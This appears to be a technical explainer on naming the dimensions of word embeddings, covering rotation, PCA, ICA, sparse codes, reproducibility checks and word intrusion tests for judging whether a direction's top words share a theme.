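# Using large language models to label the dimensions of word embeddings, and how far to trust the labels

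## Word embeddings, their directions, and what it means to name one

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary a vector, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. Engineers use these tables in translation, document search and sentiment analysis, and psychologists use them as models of what words mean.

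The numbers in a word's list come without names. The 57th might relate to size, to politics, or to nothing a person could put into words, and the table doesn't show which. The usual way to name a number is to list the words that score highest on it and look for what they have in common. People did this by eye for decades. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now do much of it because they can process thousands of word lists cheaply. How far to trust the names depends partly on the models and partly on what they are naming.

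### How a program learns the vectors

In a static embedding, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money share one list of numbers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced word2vec, the best-known method for making static embeddings. Its skip-gram version learns vectors by predicting the words near a given word. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with the sentence "the man loves his son". With "loves" as the centre word and a window of two words on either side, the program adjusts its vectors to make "the", "man", "his" and "son" more probable as neighbours. It repeats this for each centre word in the text.

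Each word $w$ has two vectors during training, $v_w$ for its turns as centre word and $v'_w$ for its turns as neighbour. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) defines the probability of a neighbour $c$ as

$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(v'_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{u} \exp(v'_u \cdot v_w)}$$

where the dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary, which is too slow in practice, so real programs use cheaper approximations.

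Suppose "cat" and "dog" both often occur near "fed", "vet" and "fur". Their vectors then need large dot products with the same neighbour vectors, and the easiest way to get them is for the two words to have similar vectors. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) attributes the method's success to this convergence. It also helps that the vectors are short. A vocabulary of 100,000 words gets perhaps 300 numbers per word, too few to store each fact separately, so the program has to find what words share. GloVe, the other static embedding common in this literature, starts from counts of which words occur near each other and produces the same kind of table.

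### Directions, poles and top words

A direction is a line through the embedding space on which every word gets a score. The score is the dot product of the word's vector with a vector $d$ of length one that points along the line:

$$\text{score}(w) = v_w \cdot d = v_{w,1}d_1 + v_{w,2}d_2 + \dots + v_{w,n}d_n$$

A raw coordinate is the simplest direction. If $d$ has a 1 in the 57th place and zeros elsewhere, the score is the word's 57th number. If $d$ has more than one nonzero entry, the score combines several coordinates. The two ends of a direction are its positive and negative poles, and the words with the most extreme scores at each pole are that pole's top words.

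One can also start from a name and look for a matching direction. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They worked with the input tables of LLMs, which assign a vector to each word or word piece before the model processes any context. Across 301 words, scores on these directions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with people's ratings, so such tables do contain directions that can be named. Labelling is the harder, reverse problem of starting with a direction without knowing whether it has a name.

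The evidence for a label is usually a list of ten or twenty top words. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) notes that in a 300-dimensional embedding, two directions at a modest angle to each other can have completely different top words. A small change in the choice of direction may therefore give the labeller, whether a person or a model, an entirely new list.

### Why a raw coordinate need not mean anything

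The table shows six words in an invented embedding with two coordinates. The two right-hand columns give the words' scores on a new pair of axes, made by rotating the original axes by about 53 degrees. The new directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| Word | Old axis 1 | Old axis 2 | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| soup | −8 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
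| bread | −4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| snow | 8 | −6 | 0 | −10 |
| rain | 4 | −3 | 0 | −5 |

On old axis 1 the top three words are snow, horse and rain, and on old axis 2 they are horse, soup and dog. A labeller who tried hard enough could find a label for either list, perhaps "things one meets outdoors". After the rotation, new axis 1 has the two animals at its positive pole, and new axis 2 has food at one pole and weather at the other. Food and weather aren't opposites, and the poles of an axis don't have to be, so each pole may need its own label.

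Yet the relations between the words have not changed. The dot product of horse and dog is 6×3 + 8×4 = 50 on the old axes and 10×5 + 0×0 = 50 on the new ones. For horse and snow, it is zero on both. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two words are, is also unchanged. It is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) compared two sets of axes for one pair of words in a real embedding and got a similarity of 0.485 on both, although different axes contributed to the total.

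Skip-gram training depends only on dot products. Rotating all the centre and neighbour vectors together leaves every probability in the formula above unchanged, so nothing in the formula favours one orientation over another. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how far embeddings vary between training runs, accordingly treats the orientation as random on every run. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a word embedding has no "privileged basis", meaning that its coordinates are no more special than any other directions. The 57th coordinate could still mean something by luck, but there is no more reason to name it than to name countless other directions.

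### Naming by hand

People were naming axes of meaning long before word embeddings existed. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues developed the semantic differential, a method in which people rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as soft–hard or rough–smooth. In one study, 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales. Many scales rise and fall together, so Osgood's group used factor analysis, which replaces many correlated scales with a few combined axes. They then named each axis by looking at the scales that had gone into it. The three axes they found were evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar structure in LLM input tables, where three axes accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation across their 28 scales.

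In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021) retell this history and criticize later researchers for taking the names as given and asking people to rate words directly on valence, arousal and dominance, the descendants of Osgood's three dimensions. In a list of about 20,000 words with such ratings, valence and dominance correlate at 0.49, so the raters did not treat them as separate. Dodds and colleagues recomputed the axes from the ratings and named the two largest goodness and aggression. They then rotated that plane by 45 degrees and got two more axes that were just as easy to name: power (from "void" and "empty" to "success" and "almighty") and danger (from "serenity" to "earthquake").

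This is the rotation problem in real data, although the data are human ratings and not a word embedding. "Success" scores −0.05 on danger and "murderer" scores 0.68, but when the axes are rotated back, their aggression scores are nearly equal, at about 0.50 and 0.54. Both pairs of axes could be given good names, so having good names was no reason to prefer either pair. Dodds and colleagues eventually preferred power and danger because those axes fit better when each word is weighted by how often people use it, a reason that does not come from the word lists.

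Readers can disagree about an axis's name even when the axis itself is fixed. *Ousiometrics* gives the name "structure" to its third axis, which runs from "stone", "protocol" and "dictator" to "confetti", "dancing" and "popcorn". Shackleton (2026), in *Essence of meaning*, a guest post on a linguistics blog, wondered whether "animacy" would be a better name. It seems to fit these particular words less well, since dictators are alive and popcorn isn't, but the suggestion is reasonable.

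Work on actual word embeddings followed the same pattern, with more calculation. *The principal components of meaning, revisited* (Westbury, Yang and Anderson, 2024) builds on an earlier study in which Hollis and Westbury named principal components, the directions that carry the most variation between words, by correlating them with known properties of words. That study covered 12,344 words in a 300-number skip-gram embedding. Of the 300 raw coordinates, 238 correlated reliably with ratings of how concrete a word is, but none above 0.39. A single principal component, the second, correlated with concreteness at 0.64, with "cynical" and "arrogant" at one pole and "rotor" and "tubing" at the other. Westbury and colleagues reversed the procedure in the 2024 paper. They looked at the components first, devised measures of what each seemed to represent, and then tested whether those measures predicted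 words' scores on the components, including in two embeddings made from other texts. Several measures predicted scores on the early components strongly, including those for emotion words and for names of people and places.

In *Traces of Meaning Itself*, Sassenhagen and Fiebach (2020) studied whether brain recordings carry information about word meaning. They needed rough names for eight components of an English embedding and eight of a German one. Three trained linguists read the seven most extreme words at each pole of a component. Each proposed a name and ranked all three proposals, and the name with the best average rank was used. All sixteen components received a label. Some are convincing, like the English "Place vs. Person", which has "location", "area" and "facility" at one pole and "poet", "aunt" and "uncle" at the other. Others fit poorly. The linguists chose "Consequences" for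 a component with "cash", "bait", "embargo", "pressure", "pump", "subpoena" and "whip" at one pole and words including "southern", "modern" and "cove" at the other. Sassenhagen and Fiebach describe the interpretations as ad hoc and subjective, and warn that different analysis settings could have produced very different components.

### Naming by dictionary

A computer can label the coordinates if someone first lists the possible labels. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, assembled 110 categories such as metals, cooking and jobs, with 6,559 different words in all, and compared them with every coordinate of a 300-coordinate GloVe embedding. For each coordinate and category, they measured how far the scores of the category's words differ from those of all other words. This comparison is essential because a category's words can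 score high on a coordinate where most words do. Words for jobs average 0.38 on coordinate 221, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 there. The difference is much larger on coordinate 57, where job words average 0.44 and the whole vocabulary averages −0.05.

Şenel and colleagues found that one coordinate was associated almost entirely with the sciences, another with a mix of housing, rooms and sciences, and a third weakly with many categories. For each coordinate, they also calculated the share of each category's words that fell near one of the coordinate's poles, and used the highest share as its score. The raw GloVe coordinates scored barely higher than vectors of random numbers, as one would expect from the rotation argument.

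The method's weakness is its list of categories, since a category missing from the list cannot become a label. People can group words in almost unlimited ways. Şenel and colleagues point out, for example, that "sun", "lemon" and "honey" go together by colour. As they added categories, scores rose for both GloVe and the random vectors, but by less each time.

*Lex2vec* (Celli, 2021) had the opposite problem of too many names. The program rescales every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 and looks up each word in an existing dictionary of word types. If a word scores above a threshold, or below one minus the threshold, the program attaches that word's dictionary labels to the coordinate without recording which pole they came from. With a dictionary of about 500 words and a strict threshold, 38.6 per cent of coordinates got no label and the average was 22 labels per coordinate. With a dictionary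 of about 6,400 words and a looser threshold, only 11.8 per cent got no label, but the average rose to 378, too many to serve as a useful name. Both methods lack a labeller that can look at a list, think of a category nobody wrote down beforehand, and name it in one short phrase, as a language model can.

### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Most of what researchers know about labels from language models comes from work on parts of neural networks rather than word embeddings. A neuron is a single unit in a network that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of input. One can therefore treat it as a direction and rank inputs by their activations. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits Bills and colleagues with the procedure that others then copied. In 2023, they showed GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, texts on which a neuron was strongly active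 and had it write an explanation. They then used GPT-4 again to simulate the neuron from that explanation.

Individual neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, which Elhage and colleagues explored in small artificial networks, is that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to recover those features. It learns to reconstruct the first network's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a dictionary typically holds between 16,384 and 262,144 features, with fewer than one per cent active on any given input. That is too many to label by hand, so the labeller is nearly always an LLM.

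Researchers label neurons and SAE features much as they label the dimensions of word embeddings, by collecting the strongest examples and asking what they share. A static embedding gives each word one score per dimension, so a researcher can list the scores of the whole vocabulary. A neuron or an SAE feature gets a new score for each word in each passage, so the researcher sees only a sample, but the labeller sees the words in context. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, show their judges passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the activating tokens highlighted, because a feature often responds to several tokens in a row. Someone labelling a word embedding sees "bank" on its own and has to guess which meaning applies. Standard SAE features also have no negative pole, since their activations never fall below zero.

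The rotation argument applies less well to neurons. Many layers apply a function to each neuron separately, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes the neurons' own axes special, unlike embedding coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the internal axes of 12 language models, excluding the input embeddings. They matched each unit of one model with the most similar unit of another. The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a tiny difference but in the same direction in all 12 pairs. Results about labelled neurons therefore need some care when applied to word embeddings, as do results about SAE features, because SAE training favours sparse features and word2vec training doesn't.

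### Three meanings of "reliable"

Someone who calls a label reliable may mean that the top words share a theme, that the label names this theme, or that the label predicts scores across the whole vocabulary. One of these can be true when another is not, and much confusion in the field seems to come from using one number to measure all three. Kim and colleagues make this complaint about SAE features, where an explanation may score low because the feature responds to a jumble or because the LLM missed a good pattern. The first problem requires a different direction, while the second requires only a better label.

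Having a theme is a property of the direction itself, so one can test for it before anyone proposes a name. Paulo and Belrose do this for SAE features by asking judges to pick the odd passage out. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell its examples from others, even when no short phrase would capture the difference. A direction could therefore pass the test and still have no good name, which is a slight problem for someone who needs a label.

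Even when a theme exists, the label can miss it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". The theme is misspelling, but a labeller that considers only meaning might wrongly answer "keeping in touch with people", since that also fits all three words.

Predicting scores across the vocabulary is the hardest test of a label, because the top words are such a small sample. Twenty words out of 50,000 are 0.04 per cent. The sixth component in the Hollis and Westbury analysis had "mango", "herbs", "buckwheat", "honey" and "edible" at one pole, and "edibleness" is the obvious name. If the name holds beyond the list, "onion" and "yoghurt" should score well above "hammer", but the top words alone can't show whether they do. For the first component of the same embedding, word frequency matched the scores best of the properties compared, with a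 correlation of 0.42 over the 12,344 words. But hardly anyone would guess frequency from the top words, which were "implement", "evaluate" and "finalize" at one pole and "cherub", "puss" and "hussy" at the other. Frequency would also be a weak label, since a correlation of 0.42 leaves over four fifths of the variation in scores unexplained.

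## Choosing directions that can be named

The orientation of a trained word embedding is arbitrary, so anyone who wants to name its directions has to choose them first. The options range from keeping the coordinates as they are to training a second network.

### Raw coordinates and principal components

Keeping the raw coordinates takes no extra work, but it does nothing to make them easier to interpret, and their top words can have little in common. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) trained a 300-coordinate skip-gram embedding on English Wikipedia and printed the top five words for each of five randomly chosen coordinates. One list was "score", "two", "best", "three" and "four", which is more or less about numbers. The other lists were less coherent, more like "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic".

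Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions by variance, a measure of how widely the words' scores spread out. It takes a table $X$ with one word vector per row and subtracts each column's average. The first component is the direction along which the scores vary most. Each later component is the direction with the most variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as coordinates. The calculation is quick and gives the same components every time.

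Words can spread widely along a direction that has no clear meaning, though. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2024) describes a typical first component as separating verbs from nouns, with later ones setting apart adjectives and adverbs, modal verbs and proper nouns. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) reports that the first few components carry word frequency. Early components often have usable names, as the concreteness component in the Hollis and Westbury analysis did. Later ones are more of a problem because PCA packs as much variance as it can into the first components, which Musil and Mareček think leaves most of the rest as noise. When they asked GPT-3.5 to find the one word that didn't belong in each list, it did slightly worse on lists from PCA components than on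 lists from raw coordinates.

PCA also can't separate two themes that carry equal variance. If music and law have equal variance, PCA can return any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane they span, including a pair that puts violins and lawsuits at the same pole.

### Rotating towards simple structure

Psychologists who used factor analysis had a remedy for axes that mix things up. They rotated the axes until each item had a few large numbers and many close to zero, an arrangement called simple structure. Park and colleagues applied this to word embeddings. They multiplied a table of word vectors $A$ by a rotation $T$ to get a new table $\Lambda = AT$, and chose $T$ to make the following quantity as small as possible:

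$$f(\Lambda) = (1-\kappa)\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{l \neq j} \lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 + \kappa\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\sum_{h \neq i} \lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{hj}^2$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the score of word $i$ on axis $j$. The first term is small when each word has large scores on only a few axes. In the invented table of the previous section, "horse" scored (6, 8) before rotation and (10, 0) after it, so the product of its squared scores fell from 36×64 = 2,304 to zero. The second term is small when each axis has only a few words with large scores. The weight $\kappa$ balances the two terms. Varimax, the best-known version, sets $\kappa$ to one divided by the number of words, which puts nearly all the weight on the first term.

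The top words improve a lot. After a closely related rotation called parsimax, five randomly chosen axes gave these lists: social networks, cell biology terms, places in the United States, words about paintings, and the words "that", "which", "when", "where" and "but". The last list is also coherent, but its words are related by grammar rather than topic.

Since an ordinary rotation preserves cosine similarities, the rotated embeddings got the same results as the original on tests of word similarity and analogy. Park and colleagues also tried oblique rotations, in which the axes need not be at right angles. These change the similarities, and they generally produced less coherent top words than ordinary rotations did. The weight also matters, since with $\kappa = 1$ the top words were hardly more coherent than those of the raw coordinates.

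### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) was originally a way to separate the voices in recordings of several people talking at once. Each microphone picks up a different mixture of the voices, and ICA estimates the individual voices from these mixtures. In an embedding, the coordinates correspond to the microphones and the themes to the speakers.

The result is a new table of scores

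$$S = XB$$

where $X$ holds the word vectors, $B$ is a square matrix with as many rows as there are coordinates, and each column of $S$ holds every word's score on one component. The calculation has three steps.

1. **Centre.** Subtract each column's average from $X$, so that every coordinate averages zero.
2. **Whiten.** Run PCA and divide each component's scores by their standard deviation. This gives $Z = XA$, in which every column has a variance of 1 and no two columns correlate.
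3. **Rotate.** Find the rotation $R$ that makes the columns of $S = ZR$ as far from a bell curve as possible. The matrix in the formula above is then $B = AR$.

After whitening, the scores have a variance of 1 along every direction, so variance can't be used to choose between directions. ICA instead uses the shape of the distribution. It looks for shapes unlike a bell curve because adding independent quantities together tends to produce a bell curve. Scores along a direction that mixes violins with lawsuits should therefore look more like a bell curve than scores along a direction with only violins or only lawsuits.

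Two common measures of shape are skewness and excess kurtosis. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with mean 0 and variance 1, they are

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_i^3 \qquad\qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_i^4 - 3$$

Skewness and excess kurtosis are both zero for a bell curve. Skewness has the same sign as the pole with the longer tail. Excess kurtosis is positive when extreme scores at either pole are more common than in a bell curve.

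Kurtosis also shows why rotation can undo a mixture. Suppose two independent components have excess kurtosis $k_1$ and $k_2$. A direction at an angle $\theta$ from the first towards the second has excess kurtosis $k_1\cos^4\theta + k_2\sin^4\theta$. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both 20, a direction halfway between the components has an excess kurtosis of 10, and rotating it towards either component raises its excess kurtosis.

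On whitened data, minimising $f$ is the same as maximising the total excess kurtosis of all the axes, whatever the value of $\kappa$. FastICA, the usual ICA program, instead maximises a measure based on $\log\cosh(s)$, because the fourth powers in kurtosis let a handful of extreme words dominate. This choice of measure is the main difference between ICA and varimax once the data are white, yet Yamagiwa and colleagues found that ICA's top words were clearly more coherent than varimax's on the same whitened embedding.

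In that embedding, a skip-gram table with 300 coordinates per word, one component had "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" among its top words, and another had "cars", "car" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" also scored high on a component whose top word was "italian", so two components describe most of what distinguishes the word. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) reports similarly clear lists from a GloVe embedding of 400,000 words, including one with "lawsuits", "lawsuit", "litigation", "suits" and "suit".

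Many components are very narrow. In an embedding of news text, Musil and Mareček found separate components for years, basketball scores, percentages, and the surnames of famous people called David. "Numbers" would be a poor label for the basketball component, and a labeller that didn't recognise the surnames would probably answer "people". Musil and Mareček also multiplied words' scores on two components of a fiction embedding, one about sound and one about animals. The words with the highest products included "growl", "barking", "purr" and "bleating". They picked their examples by hand, but these suggest that both themes extend beyond the components' top words.

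ICA has drawbacks that a plain rotation doesn't. Whitening stretches some directions and shrinks others, which changes the cosine similarities. The user chooses the number of components, up to the number of coordinates, and if the embedding has fewer real themes than that, the extra components contain noise. The order of the components is also meaningless. *Axis Tour* rearranges them so that neighbouring components have similar top words, and *SCDTour* (2025) uses this kind of ordering to merge neighbouring axes when tracking changes in word meaning.

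### Why often only one pole has a name

The table compares three invented directions, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| How the words score | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Poles worth naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bell curve | 0 | 0 | Probably neither |
| 1% near +10, 99% near −0.1 | 9.8 | 95 | Positive |
| 0.5% at +10, 0.5% at −10, 99% at 0 | 0 | 97 | Possibly both |

The second row is an exaggerated version of a typical ICA component. One word in a hundred belongs to the theme and has a high score, while all the others score just below zero. Sorting the column still gives a list of the ten or twenty lowest-scoring words, but tiny differences determine which words are on it. In a component about cars, for example, the negative pole has no theme of its own, because "not about cars" describes nearly the whole vocabulary.

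To count such components, Musil and Mareček assigned each word to the component on which it had its largest score, ignoring the sign. They called a component one-sided if more than 70 per cent of its words were at the same pole. Over several runs on a 512-coordinate embedding, they found an average of about 361 one-sided components and 161 spread-out ones, which they suspected were mostly noise. These add up to 522, ten more than the number of components. Musil and Mareček don't explain the difference, so the split is best read as roughly 70 to 30.

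FastICA can put a component's theme at either pole, because multiplying a column of scores by −1 leaves it exactly as far from a bell curve. The cars may be at the positive pole in one run and at the negative pole in the next. The usual fix is to calculate each component's skewness and reverse the sign of all its scores if the skewness is negative, so that the long tail is always at the positive pole. Musil and Mareček instead reverse the signs if the average score of the words assigned to a component is negative. When the skewness is close to zero, a few extreme words can determine its sign, so it is safer to show the labeller both poles.

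Rotated axes behave similarly. Park and colleagues measured how coherent the top words were at each pole. For parsimax, the coherence of the two poles had a correlation of −0.73, so axes with one very clear pole tended to have an unclear one opposite. The clearer pole was usually the one whose top words had the larger average score on the axis, again ignoring the sign. Some axes had two good poles that were related in an unexpected way. One had "depends", "rely" and "focused" at one end and "on", "upon" and "onto" at the other. Another paired "years", "weeks" and "decades" with "many", "several" and "ago". Words from opposite poles of these axes often occur next to each other, and a labeller that expects opposites would misread them.

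### Sparse codes

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, did away with the negative pole altogether. Their program is an early sparse autoencoder that works on static embeddings. It turns a word's 300 numbers into 1,000 activations between 0 and 1, and then tries to rebuild the original 300 from them. The activations of a word with vector $x$ are

$$z = g(xW + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Training minimises the sum of three penalties. The first is the error in rebuilding the word's vector. The second applies to any unit whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeds a target, which they set at 0.15. The third adds $z(1-z)$ for every activation, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each unit towards being either on or off for a given word.

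Each unit is still a direction in the original embedding, with a constant added and the scores limited at both ends. Words that reach the upper limit all tie at 1, so it is safer to choose the top words for labelling by their scores before the limits are applied.

For the word "internet", the most active units had top words such as "windows", "users" and "software", or "wireless", "telephone" and "cellular". One of the strongest raw GloVe coordinates for it had the top words "nhl", "writer", "writers", "drama" and "soccer". Units can also separate a word's senses. "Remote" activated one unit for mountainous country and another with the top words "button", "click" and "keyboard".

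These results take more work than a rotation because someone has to train the network and tune its settings. Subramanian and colleagues tuned theirs partly for the coherence of the top words, so some of the improvement is by design. The rebuilt vectors' correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec, although accuracy rose on several text classification tasks. With 2,000 or more units, the top words became even more coherent, but performance on other tasks dropped severely.

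### Whether a component comes back

FastICA starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step, so two runs on the same embedding can produce different components. A component that appears in only one run may reflect the starting point more than the words, so there is little point in naming it. Musil and Mareček compared two runs and report that a large proportion of components correlated strongly with exactly one component of the other run, but they don't give the figure.

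The check is simple enough to run before any labelling:

1. Run ICA twice on the same embedding with different random starts.
2. Calculate the correlation, over the whole vocabulary, between every component of the first run and every component of the second. Ignore the signs, since they are arbitrary.
3. Pair the two components with the highest correlation, set them aside, and repeat with the rest.
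4. Keep the pairs above a threshold chosen in advance, and send only those to the labeller.

A correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 is a sensible threshold for matching components between two runs. If both runs keep all the components, they are rotations of the same whitened table, so the squared correlations of one component with all those of the other run add up to 1. Any match above 0.71 must therefore be the best one available, and a component with a match at 0.9 can't correlate above 0.44 with any other component in that run. Both thresholds are also far above chance, since two unrelated directions typically correlate at about 0.06 when there are 300 components.

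Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, used a more thorough version called Icasso. They ran ICA ten times on each of three 300-coordinate embeddings made with fastText, another method for static embeddings. They then grouped each language's 3,000 components into 300 clusters by correlation. Each cluster's quality score was the average correlation among its members minus their average correlation with all other components, again ignoring signs. A score near 1 means that nearly the same component appeared repeatedly.

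The scores dropped sharply below 0.8. Above that level were 118 clusters for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese. Even in English, only about two fifths of the 300 clusters were clearly reproducible. Someone who named every component from a single run would probably name many that another run wouldn't reproduce.

A component must at least reappear when ICA is run again on the same embedding, but reappearing doesn't give it a meaning. Raw coordinates also stay the same every time one opens the same table. Testing whether a component would survive retraining requires comparing separate embeddings, which a second run of ICA doesn't do.

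### The same axes in other languages and models

To compare components across languages, Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText embeddings of seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, with 50,000 words each. They then used bilingual dictionaries to match English words with their translations, and paired English and foreign components in descending order of correlation. They did not use the translations when running ICA. The best-matched components concerned first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. PCA components matched much less well.

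ICA axes also recurred in BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Two occurrences of "shore" that meant the edge of the sea scored high on BERT's ships-and-sea axis, while one from the phrase "shore up" scored almost zero. Models that process only images also had some matching axes, including one for bottles and beer that corresponded to a word axis with "beer", "bottle" and "wine". An axis that recurs in separately trained systems is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, which is a good reason to prefer ICA axes to raw coordinates.

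The shared structure is real but covers only part of each embedding, so calling the axes universal would be too strong. Components are paired from the highest correlation down, which gives every axis a partner even when the match is poor, and the most striking pictures show the 100 best matches. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested how often the matched axes led from an English word to its correct translation. Accuracy was 19 per cent with ordinary fastText embeddings and 43 per cent with a set already aligned across languages. On the same two sets, methods that learned from translation pairs reached about 85 and 79 per cent, and PCA reached 1 and 2 per cent.

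Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a formal test. They took 118 components from each of their three languages and grouped those whose correlations were too strong to be due to chance. The 47 resulting groups contained 120 of the 354 components, about a third, and 26 of the groups included all three languages. This may understate the overlap, since only 64 of the Japanese components had passed the 0.8 mark.

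Matched components don't always fit the same label. One group had "boat", "sail" and "buoy" in English, but its top Japanese words meant fishing industry, fisherman and whaling, so an English labeller would choose "boats" and a Japanese labeller would choose "fishing". Li and colleagues asked five people who knew all three languages whether the matched components were similar enough. The raters agreed only moderately better than chance, with a kappa of 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

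### Fitting ICA to language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted ICA to two kinds of data from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The first was each model's input table, a static embedding of 50,000 to 256,000 tokens. The second was a million context-dependent internal activations from each layer.

Standard FastICA often fails on such activations. It stops only when every component has settled, so a few that keep shifting can make the fit fail for a whole layer. Liu and Han made three changes. First, they scaled every vector to length one before centring, so that a few very long vectors couldn't distort the whitening. Second, they accepted a fit if at least 95 per cent of the components had settled in the time allowed, and flagged the rest as unstable. Third, if the fit still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. The first two changes together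 raised the number of successful fits on GPT-2 Small's 12 layers from 2 to 10.

"Stable" here means that a component stopped moving within one run, which is a weaker sense than Li and colleagues use. The component might still fail to appear in another run, so the matching check is also worth doing. Flagged components should carry a warning when they go to a labeller.

The input tables gave readable components, including some for spelling. In Qwen's table, "king" and "queen" both scored high on a component that Liu and Han labelled "Royal", while "queen" also scored high on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q". They labelled the positive and negative sides of a component separately. Of the five input-table components in their random sample for human labelling, four got confident labels and had excess kurtosis between 13 and 107. The fifth got no label and had an excess kurtosis of 0.2, close to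 the 0 of a normal distribution.

Five components are too few to set a cut-off, but discarding components with excess kurtosis near zero seems an easy first filter. Some that pass will still be hard to name. One component of Gemma's internal activations had an excess kurtosis of 75, but the human labellers could tell only that it had something to do with apostrophes. Results also vary between models and texts. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applied ICA to recent models that embed whole passages, and interpreted the components from their highest- and lowest-scoring words. On an English–Finnish translation task, these words included Finnish vocabulary related to translation, but on two other data sets they formed no clear category.

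## Testing whether the top words share a theme

A language model can usually come up with a label for a list of words even if they have nothing in common, so it makes sense to check for a theme before asking for a label. The usual check is the word intrusion test, in which a human or model judge tries to find an unrelated word that has been added to a direction's top words. The intruder should be easier to find if the top words share a theme.

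### Origin in topic models

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised the test in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which are programs that summarise a collection of documents as a set of topics. Each topic assigns a probability to every word. Chang and colleagues took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder and shuffled the six. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", but they have to guess when the words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire".

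The intruder needed a low probability in the tested topic, so that it was unlikely to fit the theme by accident, and a high probability in some other topic, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. Eight paid workers answered each item, and a topic's score was the share who found the intruder. The topic models that best predicted unseen documents often had lower scores, so a good statistical fit didn't guarantee readable topics.

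One topic from *New York Times* articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the topic's words, so at most one worker found the real intruder. The other four words clearly share a theme. A low score can therefore come from one stray word as well as from a jumble, and checking which wrong word the workers chose can help distinguish the two.

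Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from the texts because early trials had required too much general knowledge. They also told the workers to go by meaning and ignore grammar and spelling. Neither rule suits word embeddings well, since some of their directions are about surnames, misspellings or parts of speech. Researchers have still adopted the test for embeddings. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), which applies it to French embeddings, describes it as the de facto way to evaluate interpretability.

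### Building an item

In a word embedding, each pole of a direction needs its own items. A typical item takes four steps to build:

1. Take four of the pole's top words.
2. Pick another direction and pole at random, and draw the intruder from the words that rank high there.
3. Check that the intruder doesn't also rank high at the pole under test.
4. Shuffle the five words.

In the main experiment on static embeddings, Musil and Mareček drew intruders from the top 10 per cent of words at another pole. They don't mention the check in step 3. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) includes it, requiring the intruder to be in the lower half of the ranking on the tested axis. Without this check, "butter" could be the intruder in an item about food.

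Drawing intruders from the top 10 per cent makes the test easy. If a theme covers one word in a hundred, nine tenths of that pool lies outside it, so most intruders will be close to random words. "Subcommittee", for example, stands out from "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" much more than "kitchen" does.

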